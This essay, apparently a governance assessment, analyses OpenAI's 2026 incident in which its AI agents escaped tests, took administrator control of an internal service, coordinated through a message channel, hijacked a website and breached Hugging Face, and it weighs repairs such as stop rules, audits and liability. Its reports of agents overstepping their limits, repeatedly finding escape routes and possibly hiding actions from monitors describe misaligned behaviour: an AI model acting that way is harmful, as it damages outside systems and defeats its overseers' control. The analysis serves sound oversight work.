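Late on 4 July, heavy use by the agents brought down an internal service. Responders found the next day that someone had gained administrator-level control of it. They took it offline, cancelled the agents' access and spent two days closing the routes they knew about. Tests of hacking ability resumed on 7 July. According to OpenAI, the leaders overseeing the response did not yet know about the message channel or see why the agents' communication mattered.

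Agents were back on the internet a day later, and they broke into Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether its own data was safe. A new alert on 19 July led OpenAI to investigate. It traced the breach to its own models on 20 July and said so publicly the next day.

Outsiders have checked only part of this history. According to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026), OpenAI asked two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to examine only events from 7 to 13 July. Their review starts on the day testing resumed, so the public has mainly OpenAI's own account of what the company decided in May and June.

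That account is candid in places, but its wording varies. The summary says some early signals "should have triggered an earlier response", which admits fault, while the technical report, published the same day, says only that they "could have". The difference may matter in court, because Alabama's attorney general had sent OpenAI a subpoena earlier that week, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*.

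### The employees' emails

At the end of September, The New York Times reported a warning that OpenAI had left out of its account. According to the article, which DT Next republished, two employees had emailed top executives months before the breach. They worried that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives replied that the tests had to move as fast as possible so that the models could be released on time. The employees said no extra security measures followed.

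OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the company was committed to safety, took every concern seriously and had internal channels for reporting problems. He also said it recognised "a need to move faster" on security. In the reported reply, he neither denied nor explained the exchange.

The Times saw the employees' messages, but it is less clear whether it saw the executives' answer in writing. An assessor should ask for the whole thread, because an executive who wrote "we have checked the barriers and they will hold, so keep to the schedule" would have made a different decision from one who mentioned only the schedule. The assessor should also find out who answered. Employees told the newspaper that Greg Brockman, the company's president, and Dane Stuckey, its head of information security, made many of the day-to-day security decisions, and that Sam Altman was not closely involved.

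The release timetable cannot fully explain the breach. OpenAI says that an experimental model it never meant to release drove most of it, so that model had no launch date. OpenAI did release the other model involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, but a decision about how closely to monitor tests would probably have covered both.

OpenAI has since confirmed the substance of the employees' worry. It already used automated monitors on much of its other work to check models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but it did not run them on these tests. Running them everywhere is expensive. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, puts the computing overhead of the new monitoring at about 20 per cent. An assessor should look for a dated request for that money and the name of whoever refused it.

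Outsiders who warned the company had a similar experience. In July, researchers at the security firm Hacktron showed OpenAI a way into its systems. Stuckey wrote that it was "pretty sad" they had gone to such lengths, though he later apologised and the company paid them $6,500. In September, OpenAI fixed a flaw reported by the Objective-See Foundation, a security non-profit, but only after one of the foundation's analysts contacted Stuckey and friends at the company directly. These warnings concerned ordinary software, but they suggest that OpenAI was more likely to act on a warning if its author knew the right person.

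### Matching each step to a fault

| Date | What the record shows | Fault it fits | Other explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Months before the breach | Executives answered a warning about monitoring by citing the release timetable | Launch dates count for more than safety, which is harder to measure | Executives trusted the barriers around the tests |
| Late May | A team saw forbidden internet access, but the company did not act on its significance | A warning got lost on the way up | Technical surprise |
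| 27 June | On-call staff let the test continue | People had to prove danger before they could stop a test | Understaffing, or too many alerts |
| 5–6 July | Staff repaired the damage, but leaders missed the importance of the agents' messages | Each team saw only its own part of the problem | Technical surprise |
| 7 July | Testing resumed | Internal tests had no strict gate | Staff believed the repairs were enough |
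| 13–20 July | OpenAI took a week to learn what its models had done | Too little spending on monitoring | Rapid growth |

Technical surprise best explains the early steps. In a July post about another persistent model, OpenAI wrote that its earlier models would stop when they met a barrier, while the new one often kept trying. Staff used to the older models could reasonably have seen the May sightings as a curiosity. This explanation gets weaker with each later date, and by 6 July the company had evidence that its own agents had taken control of one of its systems.

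Understaffing is plausible for 27 June and 4 July, since one was a Saturday and the other a public holiday. The duty rota would show how many people were working and how many alerts each had to handle. The Financial Times reported that in July OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team, which assesses catastrophic risks. OpenAI disputes this and says the team still exists (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). Even if the newspaper is right, disbanding the team in July can't explain decisions made in May and June.

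Joshua Saxe of the security firm Abundant Security told The New York Times that OpenAI's security was about what one would expect from a lab that had grown at "a blistering pace" and focused on beating competitors. That growth and focus explain the fault but don't excuse it, because executives decide how fast a company grows and how much of the new money goes to security.

The best-supported fault is that a warning was lost between the people on call and the people in charge. On 27 June, responders understood that the agents were communicating. Eight days later, the leaders handling a more serious failure either did not know this or did not grasp it. The evidence for collective denial is much weaker, since several employees saw the danger and said so. Two sightings a month apart are also too few to establish normalization of deviance.

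The public record contains very little about the directors. When OpenAI (2026) first disclosed its role, it said that the foundation's Safety and Security Committee was overseeing the review. It is unknown whether the committee had heard anything before the breach, but its June papers would show this.

### Judging June without knowing about July

Readers today know how this sequence ends, so hindsight bias makes the warnings look clearer than they were. In experiments published in 1975, Baruch Fischhoff gave people a passage about a war between British forces and the Gurkhas of Nepal in 1814. People who did not know the outcome put the chance of a British victory at about 34 per cent on average, while those he had told that the British won put it at about 57 per cent. In a second experiment, he asked people to answer as they would have without knowing the result, and knowing it still raised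 their estimates.

Knowing the outcome also distorts memory. Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth had students predict what would come of President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union in 1972. When the students later tried to recall their predictions, they tended to overstate the chances they had given to events they believed had happened. An OpenAI engineer interviewed in August may therefore sincerely but wrongly remember being worried in June. Messages written at the time, such as the employees' emails, are better evidence, but the emails are a selective record because reporters look for warnings that came true and seldom for those that came to nothing.

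Press accounts can add to the effect. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* states that OpenAI "knew" in late May that its models were reaching the open internet, but OpenAI claimed only that one team had observed it. The headline also presents a chance to respond earlier as a chance to prevent the breach entirely.

OpenAI's defence has the same problem. The company estimates that its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. But it improved those monitors after the incident to catch the kinds of behaviour its investigation had found. The fairer test is whether the monitors it had in June, with their settings at the time, would have alerted the team.

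To correct for hindsight, an assessor can rebuild the file as it stood on the evening of 27 June. She changes the names, mixes the file with nineteen other alerts from the same months, and gives all twenty to experienced engineers outside the company. If most of them would stop the test in the 27 June file and let nearly all the others run, the decision was poor when the staff made it. If they can't tell that file from the rest, the staff were unlucky. She can also ask each engineer to write down how the test might have ended harmlessly. Paul Slovic and Fischhoff found in 1977 that thinking about how the opposite result could have happened reduces hindsight bias.

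The decision to stop a test depends on the costs as well as the probability of an escape. Suppose, using invented figures, that stopping the test for two days would have cost $100,000 and an escape would do $50 million of harm. Stopping would then be worthwhile if the chance of an escape was above 0.2 per cent. Staff who had just watched agents move through the company's network could have put the chance that high without knowing what happened in July. But if they saw hundreds of such alerts a month and only one in 10,000 ever led to an escape, the chance was 0.01 per cent and they were right to carry on. OpenAI has not published the number of alerts, so outsiders can't fairly say that the person on call was careless.

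The restart on 7 July is harder to defend. By then the staff had more than one ambiguous alert to go on. They had found a serious compromise and traced it to their own tests. They fixed the weaknesses they had found, but the agents found another within a day. A cautious manager would have asked why the agents kept looking for ways out and whether anyone had seen this before. By asking the second question, she would have found the responders of 27 June and perhaps the team that saw the first signs in May.

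### Was it only OpenAI?

By the end of September, Anthropic, Meta and Google had disclosed that their own models had escaped from tests and attacked other systems, according to The New York Times. Anadolu Agency reported in July that Anthropic's models had breached three organisations during wrongly configured tests going back to April. If Anthropic found the earliest breach only shortly before announcing it, it took much longer to detect it than the week OpenAI took.

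When four companies have similar accidents within months, it becomes more believable that the cause was a technical problem nobody could have foreseen. But all four were also competing to release models quickly, so the comparison can't rule out competitive pressure as the cause.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told the newspaper that this was "in some sense" an OpenAI-specific problem. He blamed very bad security and sloppy training that had made the models prone to behave this way, but said other companies were not much better. He has long criticised OpenAI, but the company's own findings support part of his view. OpenAI found that training had sometimes rewarded models for getting around obstacles in unintended ways, and that this behaviour increased during one of the training runs for the model that led the breach.

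The count of incidents seems to support him too. The New York Times knew of about a dozen at OpenAI, the highest known number at any company. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued OpenAI in November, alleging 80 incidents and a culture that put growth ahead of safety. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

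These numbers measure different things, and they depend on how thoroughly each company searches. Suppose two companies each had 50 incidents. One searches all its logs and finds 40, while the other searches a tenth of its logs and finds four. The more thorough company looks ten times worse. OpenAI has been searching its old records since July, so to rank the companies, an assessor needs to know how many tests each one ran and what share of its logs it has read.

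### Faster alerts and two pauses

OpenAI's new alert rules address the decision of 27 June. When the most serious kind of alert comes in, the people on call must pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. The burden of proof is now on whoever wants to continue, whereas on the night before the Challenger launch, Thiokol's engineers were expected to prove that launching was unsafe. OpenAI also promised clearer rules on who can approve restarting a run, which would have mattered on 7 July, and on who can stop a run and when staff must pass a concern upwards.

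In November OpenAI announced Control Room, a system that can halt a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop, according to the Chinese technology site ITHome. In August the company's aim was to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. With the 30 minutes for ruling out a false alarm, shutdown would come about an hour after detection, if a monitor notices the problem at all. To test this, an assessor could stage a harmless imitation of the June alert on a Saturday night and time the response.

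The first training pause was partial. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the company's largest planned runs were still on hold on 18 August, while smaller training runs and tests continued. OpenAI said the work had brought "great cost and delays" to its research. It restarted its largest run on 28 August. Four days later, it announced in *Path to Astra* that its Astra model had reached the Critical level for hacking ability. If the restarted run involved Astra, an assessor should check whether the safeguards required at that level were in place before 28 August.

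On 20 September, despite the August repairs, a research model in training used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. OpenAI's review also found earlier cases of unauthorised access that nobody had noticed. This time the company stopped training and testing its most capable models for 11 days. It had not made a comparable halt after similar signs in May, June and early July, so it had become quicker to stop.

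During the pause, OpenAI had teams of its own AI agents look for ways out, and they found several, including routes to the live internet. The company repaired the flaws and resumed training on 1 October. ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI's conclusion that it had found no route that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors, which doesn't rule out a route that takes some effort to exploit.

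OpenAI announced the restart on 23 October, three weeks after it happened. A day earlier, METR and Redwood had reported weaknesses they found in a pilot review earlier in the year, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI told the two groups that it had fixed every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes. Outsiders therefore had little chance to examine the new defences before training resumed.

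### The rules by December

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, describes stricter requirements. A model now needs a safety review before it moves from research to use by staff, and another before public release. OpenAI asks for stronger evidence during training that the model behaves as intended, and has introduced safety cases. It trains its most advanced models without live internet access and monitors all internal deployments in which a model can use tools.

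The post is vaguer about who decides, saying that the company's determinations "may be reviewed" with its Safety Advisory Group and overseen by the foundation's committee. If "may" means executives choose which decisions the two bodies see, a manager in a hurry could bypass both bodies. An assessor should list every model that has moved up a stage since the rules began and check how many of those moves each body examined.

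The first big release of this period came a day before the post. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, seven weeks after shelving its predecessor and days before Anthropic's shares began trading. OpenAI may have applied the new requirements internally for weeks by then. The public can't tell, because OpenAI released the model before it published the requirements, so the dated internal version of the requirements is the document to ask for.

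OpenAI has since said, in a proposal that the Greek site InfoCom describes, that its pause put it at a competitive disadvantage and that it had to choose without knowing whether other laboratories kept comparable standards. Anthropic delayed the first stage of training for new advanced models by six weeks, but said it had decided to do so independently of any security incident. OpenAI therefore can't claim credit for that delay, but the delay is still evidence against the simple prediction that rivals will use every pause to get ahead.

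A dispute over dismissals makes it harder to judge whether warnings are now passed on more effectively. Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni for what it called a breach of trust. Korbak says the company told him he was dismissed for how he had communicated with METR, but he regarded that communication as part of his job. OpenAI says the three broke clear policies on sensitive information and that the dismissals had nothing to do with raising safety concerns.

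Both sides have some support. *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal article carried by Hindustan Times, reports that the company suspected a leak about the internal design of its models, and that some of the researchers had used disappearing messages with an outside safety researcher. A company can have good reason to protect such designs. Anthropic also withheld model designs when it gave METR's staff access much like an employee's. The three researchers say that they never received a written explanation of what they had mishandled, and that the affair has discouraged colleagues from speaking freely.

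An assessor can ask for the policy as it read when the dismissed employees sent the messages, and for the names of other people who shared similar material with METR and kept their jobs. She can also count the safety concerns staff filed in the three months before the dismissals and the three months after. A sharp fall would be a bad sign, unless the models had improved just as sharply.

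## Choosing repairs that fit the fault

The best-supported fault in OpenAI's 2026 record was that a warning did not get from the people on call to the people in charge. Taking back executives' bonuses would not have fixed that. Nor would a better hotline help at a company that already receives warnings but profits from ignoring them.

### Whether an organisation can become reliable

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), written after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that some systems would have serious accidents however well people ran them. Such systems are complex, meaning their parts interact in ways nobody planned or can see at the time. They are also tightly coupled, so one failure leads to the next before anyone can step in. A nuclear plant has both traits, whereas a university is complex but its mistakes spread slowly, and a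 dam can fail fast but in ways engineers understand. Adding safety devices to a nuclear plant can make the plant more dangerous, because it adds more parts that interact.

Perrow saw no way to manage a system that is both tightly coupled and complex, because its staff would have to follow central orders exactly to handle the coupling and be free to improvise to handle the complexity.

Todd LaPorte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts, at the University of California, Berkeley, answered that some organisations manage both. They studied aircraft carriers, air traffic control and a nuclear power station, all of which did dangerous work with very few disasters. On a carrier, officers normally give the orders, but in an emergency authority moves to whoever knows most about the problem. When a seaman on the USS Carl Vinson reported that he had lost a tool on the flight deck, the ship diverted its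 airborne planes to bases on shore until the crew found it. His superiors commended him at a ceremony the next day, but few AI companies can name an engineer they honoured for stopping work over her own mistake.

Scott Sagan tested both theories on American nuclear weapons in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). He found many close calls, where the high-reliability researchers would predict few in a force with so much money, discipline and practice. During the Cuban missile crisis, a guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing the fence, probably a bear, and raised the sabotage alarm. At an airfield in Wisconsin, faulty wiring set off the wrong alarm, and pilots who believed that war had begun ran to fighters armed with nuclear weapons. Someone had to drive onto the runway to stop them. Sagan also found that military commands had reasons to play down their near misses, so they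 learned less from them than they could have.

Sagan thought the evidence favoured Perrow, but the question remains open. Nobody has started a nuclear war by accident, and Perrow's theory is hard to refute because any safe record could be luck. Perrow himself later blamed the Challenger disaster on ordinary mismanagement, which a company can repair.

AI development is complex. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) cites OpenAI's explanation that the changes behind its sycophantic update had each looked beneficial alone but may have caused the sycophancy in combination. Tight coupling, which leaves people little time to stop a failure from spreading, is partly a matter of choice. Engineers can stop a training run without causing an accident, and OpenAI withdrew the sycophantic model in about a day. But agents that find a new way out within a day of a repair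 leave people little time to respond, and a company cannot recall a stolen copy of a model.

AI companies mostly lack the conditions for high reliability. Aircraft carrier crews repeat the same operations thousands of times and see at once when something goes wrong, whereas an AI company releases a few models a year, each unlike the last. Alerts from agents are the exception, because staff may handle enough of them to become very good at it. A company should therefore practise on alerts, and use staged releases and ways to stop so that one failure doesn't quickly set off others.

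The table matches the main faults to the repairs that act on them.

| Fault | Repair | How the repair fails |
|---|---|---|
| Executives collect their rewards before the harm appears | Deferred pay and clawbacks | Executives hide the harm for longer |
| The company gains while outsiders lose | Liability and compulsory insurance | The company cannot pay, or the insurer does not look |
| Warnings get lost or staff keep quiet | Confidential reporting and whistleblower law | Nobody with power reads the reports |
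| Reviewers depend on whoever wants the release | Independent safety staff and safety cases | The veto holder never uses the veto |
| Outsiders cannot check the company's claims | Audits and embedded evaluators | The company picks and pays the auditor |

### Pay that arrives later

An executive receives deferred pay years after she earns it. A clawback lets the company take back pay she has already received. In the trillion-dollar example, deferral would protect shareholders from the executive by stopping her from selling most of her shares before a flaw appeared. It would do very little for outsiders, because her gain from releasing the model would still be twenty times her expected loss.

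Banking offers evidence both for and against deferring executives' pay. Lucian Bebchuk, Alma Cohen and Holger Spamann calculated that between 2000 and 2008 the top five executives at Bear Stearns received about $1.4 billion from bonuses and share sales, and those at Lehman Brothers about $1 billion. Both banks then collapsed, and longer deferral would have left much of that money at risk. But Rüdiger Fahlenbrach and René Stulz found that banks whose chief executives' interests were better aligned with shareholders' did no better in the crisis. Those executives had mostly kept their shares and lost heavily, so many of them probably believed in what they were doing. Deferring pay does not correct mistakes that executives make in good faith.

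Boards also tend to use clawbacks late. Staff at Wells Fargo, under pressure from sales targets, opened perhaps two million accounts that customers hadn't asked for. The board cancelled or took back more than $100 million of two executives' pay, but only after regulators had fined the bank and the scandal was public.

The trigger for a clawback matters more than its size. Researchers who studied American companies that adopted clawbacks for misstated accounts found that managers manipulated the accounts less but made more cuts to useful spending, such as research. This is an example of the multitask problem, since the managers switched to a way of raising reported profits that the rule didn't cover. If an AI company triggered a clawback after any public accident, executives would have a reason to keep accidents private. A better trigger would be concealing a warning or skipping a required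 test, whether or not harm follows.

Safety bonuses have the same weakness. In April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig killed 11 people, nine of them employees of its owner, Transocean. Transocean later told shareholders that 2010 had been its best year for safety and paid executives bonuses partly on that basis, because its formula counted the number and potential severity of incidents across the whole fleet. After public criticism, the executives gave the safety bonuses to a fund for the victims' families. An AI company that pays its staff for a quarter without incidents will get fewer reports, and it can't tell whether there are also fewer incidents. If it wants to use bonuses to improve safety, it should pay staff for reporting incidents, including those that turn out to be false alarms.

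### Making the company pay for harm to others

Liability addresses the externality directly by making the company pay for harm to outsiders. California's case against OpenAI is an early test. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that the state accuses the company of creating a public nuisance and violating California's Unfair Competition Law. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has found.

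The law's fines are small. The state is seeking $2,500 per violation (Bonk, *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident*, 2026). If a court counted each of the 80 alleged incidents as one violation, the total would be $200,000, but it might count far more violations, such as one for every customer the company misled. The state's other demands could cost OpenAI much more. It wants a judge to order changes in how the company works and make it give up any profits from the practices at issue (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026).

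Even under full liability, a company can't pay more than it is worth, so some economists and lawyers want compulsory insurance. In the rushed-release example, an insurer covering the harm to outsiders would have to charge about $100 million for the untested model (1 per cent of $10 billion) and almost nothing for the tested one. The company would then run the tests, at a cost of $30 million, to save on the premium. But if the insurer charged the same price either way, the company would skip the tests, as it did before.

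Insurance makes a company safer only if the insurer looks closely at what it is insuring. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, collects cases in which insurers audited their customers, enforced safety codes and paid for safety research. He also reports cases in which insurers set premiums too low in order to win business, or encouraged customers to comply only on paper and hide information. He expects insurance to help most with catastrophes that hurt people other than customers, because the market does least to prevent those. His preferred law would require insurance only for catastrophes, encourage a specialist insurer that the developers might own jointly, and stop any developer from insuring itself through a subsidiary. Trout works for a company that insures AI, although he says it did not pay for the research.

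American nuclear operators have a similar arrangement. Each must contribute if an accident at any plant costs more than that plant's own insurance covers, so each has a reason to care how the others are run. After Three Mile Island, they set up an institute that inspects its members' plants, and their jointly owned insurer takes the institute's ratings into account. The AI industry could copy this more easily than most because it has so few companies. But no insurer could pay for a $50 trillion disaster, so insurance can only help with the worst cases by paying for prevention.

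### Confidential reports and protected ones

In December 1974, a TWA airliner flew into a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board, after its crew misunderstood an instruction about when they could descend. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly avoided a crash. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

Through the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which began in 1976, pilots and air traffic controllers report safety problems to NASA, which has no power to punish them. NASA removes the names before it shares anything with the regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration. Someone who broke a rule by accident and reports it within ten days can usually avoid a fine or suspension. The system has received about two million reports. Because reporting is voluntary, the reports can reveal a danger but not how common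 it is.

The AI industry had a similar failure in 2026. The Business Times' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* reports that OpenAI's agents hijacked a German website that spring and used it as a noticeboard, and that company officials kept this quiet for weeks after they learned of it. Other developers could have used the warning. Ezell and colleagues point out that public databases of AI incidents usually lack the most useful evidence, such as a model's written reasoning, and recommend that developers keep activity logs for investigators. It would be harder than in aviation to protect the identities of people who file reports. Removing a name hides one airline pilot among thousands, but if only three people were monitoring a model, their managers could guess who wrote the report.

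This repair suits honest mistakes, but staff who fear their employer need legal protection. California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the website TensorFeed. It bars developers of the most advanced models from punishing certain employees who report a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe, or a breach of the Act. If a worker shows that her report contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. Large developers must also offer an anonymous reporting channel, send monthly updates to anyone who reports a concern, and inform their directors every quarter. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation of the Act's rules on publishing safety frameworks and reporting incidents.

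The Act's whistleblower section has gaps that are easy to miss. It protects staff whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer in another role who discovers a danger may have to rely on older laws. A quarterly report to directors is far too slow when a launch is a week away. The section covers disclosures to the attorney general, federal authorities and people inside the company with the power to act, but not to outside evaluators or journalists.

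That last gap matters for the three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed. One of them says he lost his job over how he communicated with METR. Even if he is right, SB 53 might not cover what he told METR. A bill that Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in Congress in 2025 would protect a wider group of people, including contractors. Until a law covers conversations with evaluators, an assessor can ask the company to promise in writing not to punish anyone for having them.

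### Safety staff who do not report to the launch team

After Columbia, investigators told NASA to set up an independent engineering authority that would approve every waiver of a technical requirement. Headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for schedules or costs. NASA created such an authority, along with a separate safety centre that had its own staff and budget.

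The change was tested in June 2006, when NASA's chief engineer, Christopher Scolese, and its head of safety, Bryan O'Connor, recommended against the next shuttle launch because foam might still break off the fuel tank. The agency's head, Michael Griffin, overruled them. They did not appeal, because the crew could shelter in the space station if the shuttle was damaged. The flight returned safely, but that is little evidence of who was right. The two men put their objection in writing and kept their jobs, and Griffin publicly took responsibility for the decision. That was a great improvement on the evening before the Challenger launch. It also shows that independent safety staff can make an executive accept responsibility for a risk even when they cannot stop him from taking it.

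In July 2026, OpenAI moved the other way, placing its safety teams under Mia Glaese, whose new job covered both research and safety, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (2026). The company argued that this would give safety staff an earlier and more direct role in decisions about models and launches. That is a fair point, since a separate team may learn of a problem only when the model is finished. But it also means that the person who settles disagreements between research and safety is responsible for the research.

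A safety case can make such disagreements visible. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Britain began to require them for offshore oil platforms after an explosion on Piper Alpha killed 167 people in 1988. The operator has to explain why the platform is safe, so the burden of proof is on whoever wants to go ahead.

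A safety case can also become an exercise in reassurance. In 2006 a British Nimrod aircraft with a recent safety case caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the safety case was full of errors and that the people who wrote it had assumed from the start that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for 30 years. An assessor can test for this problem by asking which sentence in an AI company's safety case would have to change if the model were dangerous, and what evidence would lead the company to change it.

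OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, argues that a frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage at which a model learns from scores on its attempts at tasks, should continue only if it has a structured safety document. It calls full safety cases an aspiration, because each new level of capability brings behaviour that is hard to foresee. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, several senior managers, including a head or vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, would review each document, and any of them could veto the run. A run would pause automatically if nobody acknowledged a serious alert in time. The Indian Express's *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the guidelines cover only this stage of training, not the use of a finished model inside or outside the company.

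This is a clear improvement because it adds a review at the point where the 2026 incidents began. But the vetoes offer less protection if one holder reports to another. If the head of safety always sides with her boss in research, the three reviewers count as only two. At the error rates used earlier, the share of unsafe models that pass then rises from 0.8 to 4 per cent. The head of safety reported to a research vice-president under the July arrangement.

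The proposal would also count the safety case in the performance reviews of the managers in charge of training. That would encourage them to take it seriously, but also to make it look good. An assessor should check whether anyone has received a strong review after a safety case stopped a training run. If no one has used a veto in two years, the assessor can give the veto holders the file of an old model with a serious known flaw, without identifying the model, and see whether they veto it.

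### An auditor whom somebody else pays

A company that hires its own auditor can also replace them. Esther Duflo and colleagues tested the effect of this in an experiment with 473 factories in Gujarat, India, published in 2013. Factories there normally chose and paid their own pollution auditors, who reported a suspicious number of readings just under the legal limit when the true readings were often well above it. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors by lottery, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had someone repeat a sample of their measurements. These auditors were 80 per cent less likely to falsely report that a factory met the limit, and the factories then polluted less.

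Auditors who judge AI models face the same pressure as those who measure smoke, though their task is harder. That pressure is the main weakness of the White House Accord, which six companies signed on 29 September 2026. Each promised internal controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee to receive the reports. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, notes that the accord is voluntary, so a company that breaks it faces no penalty. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that it names no common auditor or testing method. Desai (2026), whose own firm sells such audits, asks in *Schellman CEO* who will audit the auditors.

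The Accord now has dates. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, the companies agreed on 3 December to hire the auditor and form the internal team by 31 December 2026. They are to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027, and will "aim" to have the board committee meet by then. An assessor can check in February whether each step has happened. She should also ask who chose the auditor, how long the contract lasts, and whether the auditor's reports go to the committee before managers can edit them.

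State law can also compel companies to act. California's governor signed AB 1405 and SB 813 on 9 September 2026, and The Business Times reports that they set up a framework for independent evaluation and audits. New California laws normally take effect on the following 1 January, although particular duties may start later. As introduced in 2025, AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to register with the state and let people report auditors' misconduct. An early version of SB 813 would have given companies with an approved certificate a defence in some lawsuits. An assessor should check whether the final text kept that defence, because it would weaken liability in exchange for an audit.

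Illinois also has an audit measure, SB 315. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*, reports that OpenAI wants a similar federal framework that would replace state laws on the same risks. State audit duties might therefore not last. Under OpenAI's proposal, federal evaluators would have to test the most capable models but could only recommend changes, not block a release.

Whether any of these laws will change a decision depends largely on the size of the fine. The company in the rushed-release example came out $20 million ahead on average by skipping the tests. Even if it were sure to be fined $1 million, the most SB 53 allows for one violation, it would still come out $19 million ahead on average. A law with small fines can still work if it forces the company to publish something embarrassing or lets a court stop the release.

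Embedded evaluators see more than an auditor who visits once a year. OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November, and said the arrangement supported its commitments under the Accord. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* sets out Apollo's terms. Six people will work inside the company for four months and publish two reports. They will test, among other things, whether training rewarded models for working against their developers, and whether OpenAI would detect a model that did. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential details, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

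Those terms are better than silence, but they fall short of the access "like an employee" that Sam Altman promised in September. In WXPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, says that only two of the four groups seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. If someone who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before a substantive conversation. Under this rule, the responders of 27 June could not have told Apollo what they had seen without OpenAI knowing. OpenAI replies that evaluators can ask to speak to other people and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

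Other proposals would make the auditor less dependent on the company's money or consent. TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world* describes Demis Hassabis's plan for a testing body that all the AI companies would fund, with a mostly independent board. Companies would give it their models up to 30 days before release, voluntarily at first. Shared funding is close to what worked in Gujarat, as long as no company can choose its own examiner or withhold its share. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) would go further and put dedicated examiners inside the companies, as the government does at large banks and nuclear plants. Examiners who stay in one place for years may start to think like the people they examine, so they should rotate.

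### If only two or three changes are possible

The assessor should begin with a rule that automatically stops work when a serious alert arrives during training, testing or internal use. Only a named person outside the launch team can restart the work, and they must give written reasons. The rule works even if nobody is brave enough to object or recognises the danger at once, and it would have applied to the failures of 27 June and 7 July. A company can adopt it in weeks, without waiting for a new law or a new [board structure](#).

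The next repair is an outside examiner who is paid from a common fund, can read the logs, and has the right to talk to any employee and publish what she finds. Without her, the stopping rule will probably weaken, as NASA's launch constraint did when managers waived it six times. Her reports would also show which fault the company really has.

The third choice depends on that diagnosis. If warnings are getting lost, the assessor should ask for confidential reporting to someone outside the chain of command. If executives can sell their shares before a flaw appears, she should ask for deferred pay that the company can claw back if they hid warnings. If the executives read every warning and went ahead because the company stood to gain, neither of these will help. She should then push for liability and compulsory insurance, or for an agreement on pace if pressure from rivals is the cause.

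She should refuse some offers even if the company would spend money on them. A bonus for a year without incidents, a hotline that the same managers answer, and a fourth signature on the same test report would all let the company say it had acted, and the bonus could leave her knowing less than before.
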